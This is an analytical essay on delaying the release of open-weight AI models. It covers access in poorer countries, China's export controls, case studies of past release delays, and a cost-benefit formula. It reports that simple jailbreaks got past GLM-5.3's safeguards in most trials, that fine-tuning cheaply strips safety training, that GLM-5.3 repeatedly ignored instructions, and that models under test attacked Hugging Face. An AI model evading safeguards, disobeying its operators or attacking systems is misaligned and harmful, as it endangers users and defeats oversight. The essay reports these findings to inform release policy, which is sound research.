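Running K3 takes 16 H200 chips, which cost about $510,000, nearly the whole budget of Latam-GPT. Most governments could afford that. The electricity demand is also modest, at up to 700 watts per chip, or about 11 kilowatts for all 16, plus cooling. But the supply has to be steady, and somebody has to keep the machines running. One installation would probably serve a ministry or a university, not a whole population.

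India could almost certainly run the largest open models, since it is backing attempts to train models from scratch near the frontier, which takes far more computing power. Rich countries such as Japan and South Korea are doing the same. Chile's project has so far relied on Amazon's cloud, so a K3-sized model there would probably run on a foreign host. Uganda and Kenya appear in these examples only as users of small models. The larger Sunflower model fits on a single H200, and the smaller one, compressed to four bits per weight, would fit on a good gaming card. A country's best-known project is a crude guide to its computing power, so this ranking could be wrong in places.

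CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that US hardware export controls aimed at China could also make it harder for developing countries to build their own systems, and could push them towards Chinese suppliers.

If most poorer countries depend on small models, a safety delay that covers only the largest models will rarely affect them, except by holding back small models that imitate the large ones. A delay on every open model would affect projects like Sunflower, whatever the size of their base model.

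### Who uses which models, and where

Good figures on open-model use in poorer countries are scarce, and the ones that people quote most often measure something else.

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half, with use nearly twice as high in rich countries as in developing ones. According to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*, DeepSeek's market share reached 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia. Belarus, Cuba and Russia are all under US sanctions, which probably leaves them few American alternatives. EMARKETER attributes DeepSeek's growth in poorer markets partly to its free chatbot. The chatbot is a hosted service, so its users would still have it if DeepSeek held back its next set of weights.

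*The ATOM Report* (2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025, and that the gap had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. But these figures group downloads by where the models' developers are based, so they can't show how many came from Ghana or Peru.

Downloads also differ from use. A single copy of Llama could serve all three million mothers on PROMPTS, while a software test that downloads the same model every night would add hundreds of downloads a year without helping anyone. Counting requests avoids this problem, but only covers platforms that publish their counts. The share reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* comes from OpenRouter alone, where most people reached by text message in rural Kenya will not show up.

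For public projects, the best evidence is an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's authors, covers 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they were made, 23 use an existing open model at least in part, and 17 start from scratch. The 23 projects name 36 base models. Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Gemma for six and Qwen for five.

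Chinese models are therefore far less dominant in government projects than in downloads. This may be partly because many of the projects began when Llama was the obvious choice. The index also includes rich countries such as Denmark and Taiwan, so it isn't a sample of poorer countries.

### Depending on one supplier country

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models in the index. A government that builds on one of these models can keep the version it has, but it depends on the supplier for the next one. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said the company's new Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Projects built on Llama already face a delay with no end date.

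Some projects have moved to Chinese models. Only one project in the index used Qwen before 2025, and then one more adopted it in each quarter of that year, including one in Uganda. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, argued that developing countries with access to American open models might use rival states' models less, or not at all. A delay that applied only to American weights would make these countries more likely to use rival states' models.

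Changing supplier does not always reduce dependence. When Jacaranda replaced Llama with Gemma, it swapped one American company for another. An adopter that switches from Llama to Qwen relies on the Chinese government's export policy as well as Alibaba's business plans.

### China's draft export controls

Poorer countries could lose access to new weights even if no Western government or company delayed a release. From June 2026, Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China.

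A much milder proposal followed on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, but the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so existing Qwen and DeepSeek weights would stay available.

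China's Ministry of Commerce proposes automatic licences for new open-source releases, a process it says amounts to approval on filing (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The controls apply to installing a restricted model on servers abroad, although a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud may qualify for an automatic licence. They do not apply to access through an API, a website or an app, or to lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

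This arrangement is awkward for a country that wants control over its AI. A foreign ministry could freely use a restricted Chinese model through Alibaba's website, but Alibaba might need a licence to install that model in the ministry's own data centre. Publishing the weights avoids most of this difficulty, as long as the licences are still granted automatically.

The draft bans the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model may be able to do both, so whether it can be exported could depend largely on how officials apply the technical thresholds. The ministry also promises extra help with technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China supports. Access for countries outside it could depend on diplomacy.

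Exporters must now register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, the country and the intended use, according to the notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026). This requirement took effect at once and applies until the final list comes into force. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The announcement came six days after the rule began, so registration has hardly slowed either company. Still, the Chinese government could now use this procedure to slow or stop a release, and nobody abroad would have a say.

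### Countries with weak defences

The case for delay may also be strongest in some of the countries that most want open weights. An attacker who downloads a capable model can use it against targets anywhere, and a hospital with old software and no security staff is an easy one. The difference in harm between rich and poor countries could be even greater in biology. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, countries with few laboratories and hospital beds would detect it later and treat fewer people. They would also probably wait longer for vaccines, as many did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

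This argument supports a delay only if the country can use the time. A country can't build a disease-surveillance system in a few months, and a clinic where nobody installs software fixes will be about as exposed at the end of the delay as at the start. The delay may still spare the clinic some attacks in the meantime, but help with patching might protect it for longer.

Stanford FSI reports that large cross-border risks such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty in emerging economies. Governments there tend to see these risks as remote, or as less urgent than job losses and dependence on foreign suppliers. These governments may be underestimating their exposure, and the memo suggests that a serious attack on critical infrastructure could change their priorities. But a developer that cites the safety of poorer countries as a reason to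 delay a release should at least ask those countries' health ministries and cybersecurity agencies what they would do with the extra months.

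## Judging what a waiting period teaches

A waiting period can produce evidence of misuse by real users, results from outside tests, fixes to the model, and time for defenders to prepare. Only the evidence from real users requires the developer to host the model publicly. Outside testers can work under a private agreement, and the developer can retrain the model before anyone else uses it.

A waiting period can reduce harm even if nobody learns anything new about the model, as long as somebody uses the time to fix software or improve other defences. Whether a wait is meant for testing or for defence affects how long it should be, because tests usually take weeks and defences often take much longer. If a developer wants six months to find out whether a model is dangerous, an assessor should ask what the developer expects to learn after the second month.

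### How past waits ended

The table lists five models whose developers waited before publishing the full weights.

| Model | Length of the wait | What the public could use meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Nine months | Weights of smaller versions | Full weights published |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | About three weeks past the planned date | Nothing | Weights published |
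| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 11 days | Hosted model | Weights published on the announced date |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, 2026) | Two weeks | Hosted model | Weights published roughly on schedule |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta, 2026) | 71 days | Hosted model | Weights published after extra safety training |

All five waits ended in publication, but these cases can't rule out that waiting sometimes changes a decision. When a developer waits and then decides not to publish, outsiders see only another closed model.

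In 2019 OpenAI worried that GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, might help people write phishing emails, so it published the model in stages. According to dates from OpenAI's report, quoted in the forum post *Staged release*, a version with 124 million weights came out in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI later wrote that it felt confident enough to publish the full weights because it had not observed significant misuse.

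The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe. People ran the smaller versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did, and spammers had no reason to report their use. The version released in February 2019 was also a poor guide to the full model because it had only a twelfth as many weights. The August version had half as many, so OpenAI probably learned more in the last three months of the staged release than in the first six.

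The staged release did help defenders. In May, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so that people could train software and human readers to recognise machine-written text. This didn't require the full model's weights, and it may have been the most useful result of the nine months.

The wait for gpt-oss was much shorter and involved a better test. The Decoder reported that on 12 July 2025, days before the planned launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time to review "high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. The tests included worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains copies of its model to be as harmful as possible. This gives a rough idea of what a skilled criminal could do with the weights.

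OpenAI published gpt-oss in early August, partly because the model was behind the frontier, as AI Frontiers noted. If a fine-tuned copy had been better than existing models at helping someone make a pathogen, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to hold back the release. Testing that copy could therefore have changed the decision, although it didn't, and the test didn't require the public to use the model first.

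### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot began hosting K3 on 16 July 2026 and said straight away that the weights would follow on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The British and American institutes published their joint test on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, so it could in principle have influenced the release.

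The testing was also incomplete. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks. The estimate is less certain than those for every other model, which used more tasks and covered more kinds of hacking. UK AISI had planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public, which was too late to inform the decision to publish them.

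The marginal risk of releasing K3 depended on how it compared with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so the release did make a better hacking tool publicly available. The result that drew most attention was K3's gap with the leading American models, which scored 76%. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks.

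Moonshot published the weights on the date it had announced. The eleven-day wait was probably not meant as a safety check, since Chinese developers commonly leave about that long between launching a model and publishing its weights.

### What Meta did in 71 days

When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026, LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, listed it as proprietary with no public weights. Five days later Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face (2026) announced the same day. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta also promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to the analyst, Meta returned to open models because the cost of running AI had surged and companies wanted more control over the models they used.

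Meta kept the promise on 15 October and called the published version Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is Muse Spark 1.2. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave this version additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework.

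The wait therefore seems to have produced a repair, but its quality is hard to judge because Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report. If Muse Spark 1.2, like the earlier Muse Spark, depends on safeguards to stay below Meta's "high risk" threshold, the extra training offers limited protection, because anyone who downloads the model can undo it. The training would still help a company that runs the model as published and doesn't want it to give customers dangerous answers.

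In its announcement, Meta doesn't report learning anything from people using the hosted model. Even if it did, the extra training made the published model different from the one its customers had been using. A developer that repairs a model at the end of a wait needs to test it again, because some of the evidence from the wait may no longer apply.

The timing also fits a commercial motive. By October Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta had less to lose commercially from publishing Muse Spark 1.2 once it had a better model to sell.

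### What testers found after GLM-5.3's release

Z.ai used its two-week wait for safety tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a tiered programme that let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws in software, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score.

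Z.ai published that score at launch, before it released the weights. It also reported a timed test, described by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 181. Z.ai therefore knew, and had disclosed, that its model was much better at building attacks than any earlier open model, but it still released the weights.

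Most of the independent evidence came later. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In a report Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.

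Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to criminals, while also helping people who defend their own systems. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers worry about open models, so it matters that others found similar results. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超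 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The Japanese result largely confirmed what Z.ai had said eleven weeks earlier. Anthropic's safeguard tests added more, but they may matter less for the weights than the percentages suggest, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The tests mainly show that an attacker doesn't need the skill to retrain the model.

The dates of these reports suggest roughly how long a useful testing period would be. CAISI and Anthropic published within five weeks of the weights' release, Irregular's results appeared after 62 days, and Japan's institute took 63. CAISI had finished testing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release. If Z.ai had given all four organisations private access to the weights and waited to publish them, it could have had two of the reports after five weeks and all four after nine. The testing itself may have been quicker, since organisations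 also spend time writing and checking reports, but they may be slower to test a model that nobody can download yet.

Publishing a model also produces evidence about misuse, but that evidence is hard to interpret. Blanco reports that on 6 October Nathan Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. But an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai, and victims usually can't tell which model wrote the attack code.

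Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls it the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He doesn't blame an open model for it, and it would be a mistake to count it as a result of releasing GLM-5.3. But it shows why a quiet first month is a poor basis for calling a release safe.

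### What hosted use cannot show

Providers do catch misuse of hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

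That is a good reason to monitor a hosted model, but monitoring does less to prepare for an open release, because many of those safeguards stay on the provider's servers.

Criminals also know that a provider may be watching. A careful criminal can use another model until the weights are out, especially if the developer has announced the date. With K3, the wait was less than two weeks. Criminals who misuse a hosted model are therefore likely to be more careless and impatient, on average, than those who would misuse the weights.

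Suppose 20 criminal groups would use a model's weights for hacking, but 15 of them avoid the hosted version. If the developer catches two of the other five, it has found a tenth of all the groups. A real developer would know only how many groups it had caught.

Filters further limit what a developer can learn during a waiting period. If a service refuses to help with exploits, the developer can count the requests but can't see how much damage the answers would have done. Removing the filters could provide better evidence, but it would also help whoever is asking. A private test avoids this trade-off. For their comparison with K3, the British and American institutes tested American models with the service-level safeguards switched off, which no provider would do for all its customers.

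The biggest gap is that altered copies of the model don't exist yet. After release, people will remove its refusals, fine-tune it on material its developer left out, and connect it to tools the developer never tried. OpenAI made this point to the US government in 2024, when it recommended testing an open-weight model with the modifications a malicious person could feasibly make.

Months of hosting may also miss a catastrophic use that only one customer in many millions would attempt.

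Hosting a model before release therefore gives stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If a developer finds serious misuse despite its monitoring and filters, it should expect worse from the published weights. A developer today that found none in three months of hosting would have only slightly better grounds for saying that publication is safe, though people who want to publish often take comfort from OpenAI's experience with GPT-2.

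### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Glasswing is the best evidence of what defenders can do with a few months and a capable model, although it was not a waiting period in the usual sense, because Anthropic has not promised to publish Mythos Preview's weights. The defenders' head start lasted from April until late August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

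A count of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer people became, because someone has to write a fix for each flaw and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that a burst of new fixes can even help attackers until users install them. An assessor should ask for the number of serious flaws fixed and the share of users who have installed the fixes.

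Many flaws also seem to remain. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, or about nine per project. Of these, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Z.ai announced this four months after Glasswing began. Some of the flaws may already have been on Anthropic's list, but defenders seem unlikely to find everything in a few more months.

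By October, there may have been too few people to deal with the flaws. Lambert's best guess is that Black October reflected a faster behind-the-scenes effort to patch the internet, and he cites a report that incident-response teams were under strain. If those teams are overloaded, giving more organisations a model that finds flaws would mostly add to their backlog, though extra time would still help them work through it.

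OpenAI compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure, the custom by which a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it secret while the software's owner prepares a fix. The comparison is good up to a point, but responsible disclosure concerns a particular flaw, which the researcher can publish once the fix is ready. A model can find an unknown number of flaws, so there is no obvious point at which defenders are ready for its weights to be released.

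Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting Mythos kept the best tool from most defenders while attackers could already download something nearly as good. Mythos ran on Anthropic's servers, where staff could watch for misuse, so he thinks wider access would have done more good than harm. His objection is to giving access only to a chosen few, and a developer could partly answer it by hosting a model for everyone during the waiting period. Small security firms could then use it too, if filters didn't block them as suspected attackers.

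Defenders sometimes need the weights themselves. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. During a delay, defenders would have to work with the older open models already available, which may be good enough.

In biology, where defences take years to build, the most useful preparations don't depend on any one AI model. Governments can start now on both of OpenAI's examples, screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving public health systems' ability to spot outbreaks.

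### The warning that closed models already give

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that closed models already provide a warning period. They have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, so if open models are going to become dangerous, people should have about six months to notice and prepare. His argument is about AI systems that might turn against humans, and it assumes that companies keep the closed ones under control, but it works at least as well for hacking.

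Anthropic announced in April that a closed model could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and it expected the ability to spread. Anyone who took the announcement seriously had more than four months to prepare before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and Z.ai's wait added two weeks. Developers of open models can also learn a good deal from Anthropic's misuse reports about what criminals try to do with capable models, without hosting a model themselves.

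This greatly reduces what a long hosted wait can teach about an open model that follows the frontier. But a closed model's abilities are only a rough guide to those of a particular open one. K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within six weeks of each other and were roughly level on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, yet GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and K3 scored 32%. Someone judging them by general scores would have missed the difference that mattered most for a decision about hacking risk.

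The speed of GLM-5.3's improvement was also hard to foresee. Z.ai made the model by further training GLM-5.2, released in June, without changing the design. Anyone forecasting from the time it takes to build a new model from scratch would probably have expected the improvement later.

So testing the particular model provides information that closed frontier models can't, but that doesn't mean the developer should host the model for months. The joint test of K3 took a week, and with private access to the weights the institutes could have run more of their usual tests and tried fine-tuned copies. Closed frontier models provide very little evidence about fine-tuned copies, because outsiders can't freely modify a closed model.

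Early warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and Alexander doubts that governments will. He thinks the public resists paying for protection against a threat that hasn't arrived, then demands action once it does. He would therefore rather wait for what he calls a "foreshock", such as an expensive series of hacks or a small AI-assisted attack with anthrax, than put political effort into restricting open models now. He expects governments would then respond before anything much worse happened.

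That seems plausible for hacking, where attacks are common and damage tends to grow in steps. It is less reassuring for biology. Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that models might be able to help with a very large attack before any small one occurs. A government that acts after a small attack can also stop only later releases.

His argument is about whether campaigners should push for a ban, which would lose them a lot of goodwill and probably fail. A developer doesn't face that problem, because it can hold back its own weights for a month without persuading a legislature. But it shouldn't expect a foreshock during that month, since an attack using someone else's model could come at any time.

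Alexander's six months also shrink as an open model approaches the frontier, and disappear once it gets there. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model on launch day, no earlier closed model would have shown what people do with its new abilities. *Staged release* argues similarly that caution with closed models adds little when a model is a small step beyond what people already have, and more when the step is large or the developer is bad at testing. If a frontier model were hosted before its weights were released, even flawed evidence from that use would be new, and defenders would get their first chance to work with the model before attackers could run it in private.

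## Weighing the losses against the information

Most delays yield little information about how safe a model's weights would be to release. Even a little information may justify a delay if the possible harm is huge and the delay causes only small losses, so an assessor has to compare the gains and losses in the same unit. Assessors usually use dollars, though dollars are a poor measure of lost research and lost lives.

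Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today and is thinking of waiting *d* months. The wait may reveal that the model is dangerous while the developer can still withhold it, and it gives defenders time to prepare. Against this, outsiders lose something every month, and a false alarm may keep a safe model from them for much longer. The wait is worth its cost when

*p* · *s*(*d*) · *q* · *H* + *B*(*d*) > *C* · *d* + *F*

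| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model is dangerous |
| *s*(*d*) | Chance that a wait of *d* months reveals the danger in time, if there is one |
| *q* | Share of the harm that withholding the weights prevents, given other models |
| *H* | Harm from publishing the weights of a dangerous model |
| *B*(*d*) | Value of what defenders do with the time |
| *C* | Loss to outsiders for each month of delay |
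| *F* | Expected cost of false alarms |

The first four terms are multiplied together, so if any of them is close to zero, the information from waiting is worth almost nothing. For example, waiting can't reveal a danger that isn't there, and withholding a dangerous model prevents nothing if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

Nobody can misuse the weights during the wait, a smaller benefit that the formula leaves out. An assessor who expects attackers to start immediately can add it to *B*.

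### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose each month of delay costs outsiders $200 million and the developer waits three months, for a total of $600 million. The model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the wait has a 20% chance of revealing the danger, and withholding the weights would then prevent half of the harm. *B* and *F* are zero.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.2 by 0.5 gives 0.001, so on average the wait prevents a thousandth of *H*. That is worth more than $600 million only if *H* exceeds $600 billion. If the wait has only a 2% chance of revealing the danger, *H* must exceed $6 trillion.

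For comparison, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, and the Covid-19 pandemic cost trillions. One dangerous model could contribute to many cyberattacks, but it would take 60 the size of NotPetya to reach $600 billion. With these inputs, a three-month wait is hard to justify by the risk of hacking alone, though easier if the model might help someone start a pandemic.

### Which inputs matter, and how well anyone knows them

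The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $600 billion |
| Monthly loss of $50 million | $150 billion |
| 5% chance that the model is dangerous | $120 billion |
| 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous | $6 trillion |
| 80% chance that the wait reveals the danger | $150 billion |
| Withholding prevents only a tenth of the harm | $3 trillion |
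| Defenders' preparation worth $300 million | $300 billion |
| False alarms with an expected cost of $60 million | $660 billion |

The false-alarm figure assumes a 5% chance that a false alarm will delay a safe model by another six months. If defenders' preparation is worth more than $600 million, the three-month wait is worth its cost even if nobody learns anything about the model.

*C* is the easiest input to estimate. Open models together directly saved customers roughly $30 million to $100 million a month in 2025, and the figure has probably grown since. One model accounts for only part of those savings, but research losses add to the total. The lag between models gives a rough idea of *q*. There is much less evidence about *s*, because measuring it would require a number of models that turned out to be dangerous and a record of how many were caught during a delay.

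*H* is the hardest number to estimate from the evidence, and *p* is nearly as hard. They also depend on each other, because a stricter definition of "dangerous" lowers *p* and raises *H*. It helps to calculate the value of waiting separately for each kind of harm. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage through hacking, a wait would reveal this half the time, and withholding the model would prevent a fifth of the damage. Waiting is then worth $200 million. Suppose the same model also has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a $10 trillion epidemic, with *s* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5. That adds $1 billion, so five-sixths of the total value of waiting comes from the epidemic, whose probability and damage nobody can measure.

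More elaborate models have the same problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes the size of the harm and compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with removable safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, publication with safeguards did best in 43.6% of cases, the head start in 31.3% and permanent control in 18.3%. But permanent control did best in 7.7% of cases when Commey used narrow ranges for the inputs and 32.3% when he used wide ones. The shares mainly show how much the answer depends on which input values the analyst considers possible, and Commey warns against reading any of them as probabilities.

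### Who the delay actually delays

A single value for *q* hides large differences between attackers. A government or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, imitate the hosted model or use a foreign one. A bored teenager mostly uses whatever model is free. Many defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, also have few options besides free models.

Commey treats the time each group needs to find an adequate substitute as random. With his illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months. After a year of restriction, about 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate publication would therefore have added more to what defenders can do than to what attackers can do. The comparison reverses if defenders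 find substitutes faster than attackers, or if the model is much more useful for attack.

Opportunists who have no other way to get the ability gain nearly all of it from publication. So *q* may be low for a foreign intelligence service and high for amateurs, and an assessor should estimate the harm from each group separately.

Hosting also leaves some misuse possible, which lowers *q* further. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a closed model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. A provider can watch for this and close the account.

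Speed matters for *B* as well. Defenders get an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Commey gives the probability as

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a three-month head start works 42% of the time and a six-month one 60%. No length does better than 72%, because some attackers will always get there first. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, even a full year works only 11% of the time. A developer that wants to justify a wait by its value to defenders therefore needs evidence about how fast they deploy fixes.

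### How long to wait

The break-even test shows whether a given wait is better than publishing at once, but not whether a shorter wait would be better still.

Each extra month costs *C* and brings some additional chance of finding a danger, plus some additional preparation. As long as the extra month brings in more than it costs, it makes sense to keep waiting. The best length is where the two are equal:

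*p* · *q* · *H* · *s*′(*d*) + *B*′(*d*) = *C*

Here *s*′ and *B*′ are the increases in *s* and *B* from one more month. The table continues the illustrative example with *H* at $1 trillion, *B* and *F* at zero, and invented values for *s*. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Months waited | *s* | Gain from the last month | Cost of the last month | Total gain minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
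| 1 | 0.10 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| 6 | 0.235 | 25 | 200 | −25 |

A five-month wait passes the break-even test here, but it is worth $250 million less than a two- or three-month wait. A developer that proposes five months therefore needs to compare it with shorter waits as well as show that its benefits exceed its costs.

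The real values of *s* probably flatten out in a similar way, since the four outside testers of GLM-5.3 all published within about nine weeks. Preparation may follow a different pattern. If a fix takes five months to write and users install it in the sixth, *B* barely changes for five months and then jumps. A developer that stopped waiting as soon as one month's losses exceeded its benefits would publish before the wait became useful. It is safer to compare the totals for several lengths of delay.

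Commey similarly found that, in one part of his model, the best head start was either a few days or close to the two-year maximum he allowed. Neither was noticeably better than publishing immediately with safeguards.

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, a paper on testing chemicals for toxicity, counts the delay a test causes against the value of its result. By that standard, the one-month wait in the table is better than the six-month one, even though the longer wait is more than twice as likely to reveal a danger.

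### When waiting can't change the decision

Information about a model is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change what the developer does. If the developer will publish on the announced date whatever happens, or has already decided never to publish, a three-month wait has no information value, however many tests people run in the meantime. The wait may still help defenders, but then *B* alone has to outweigh all the losses from the delay.

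*Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model in which a decision-maker can adopt a technology, reject it, or pay to learn more. The best policy is to adopt above an upper threshold, reject below a lower one, and gather information only between the two. For open weights, this means that a developer should release a clearly safe model now, withhold a clearly dangerous one, and wait only when the model's safety is in doubt.

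An assessor can also set an upper limit on the value of the information gained by waiting. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to the evidence that new medical tests need, explains that health systems estimate what perfect information would be worth and use it as an upper limit on research spending. The equivalent here is *p* · *q* · *H*, the value of a wait certain to reveal any danger. In the worked example, this is less than $600 million whenever *H* is below $120 billion, so the information from a three-month wait would be worth less than the wait costs, whatever the value of *s*.

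The break-even formula has a gap, though. It compares waiting with publishing at once and ignores the option of never publishing. Suppose the weights would be worth *C* a month to outsiders for *n* months, until equally good ones replaced them. Leaving out *B* and *F*, waiting beats publishing at once if

*p* · *q* · *H* > *C* · *d* / *s*

After the wait, some danger remains that nobody has found. Publishing at that point is better than never publishing only if the remaining benefit exceeds the remaining expected harm, or approximately

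*p* · *q* · *H* < *C* · (*n* − *d*) / (1 − *s*)

Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than *d*/*s*. A three-month wait with a 20% chance of revealing a danger makes sense only if the weights would stay useful for more than 15 months. With a 2% chance, they would have to stay useful for over 12 years. For a two-month private test that caught 60% of dangers, they would have to stay useful for only about 3.3 months.

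This result is useful because it doesn't depend on *p* or *H*, which nobody knows. If an American frontier model would keep its lead over other open models for four to seven months, a three-month wait has to catch at least 43% of dangers to be the best choice based on the information alone. If it catches fewer, waiting could be the best choice only if defenders used the time well. Otherwise, the developer should either publish now or not publish at all, depending on how bad it thinks the danger is.

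### Irreversibility

The formula already counts irreversibility, which people who favour waiting often give as an extra reason to delay. If a developer could recall published weights, it could release the model now, see what people did with it, and withdraw it if necessary. Because it can't, finding a danger after publication is nearly useless, so finding one beforehand is very valuable. Adding a further allowance for irreversibility would count the same harm twice, unless it covered some lasting loss that *H* leaves out.

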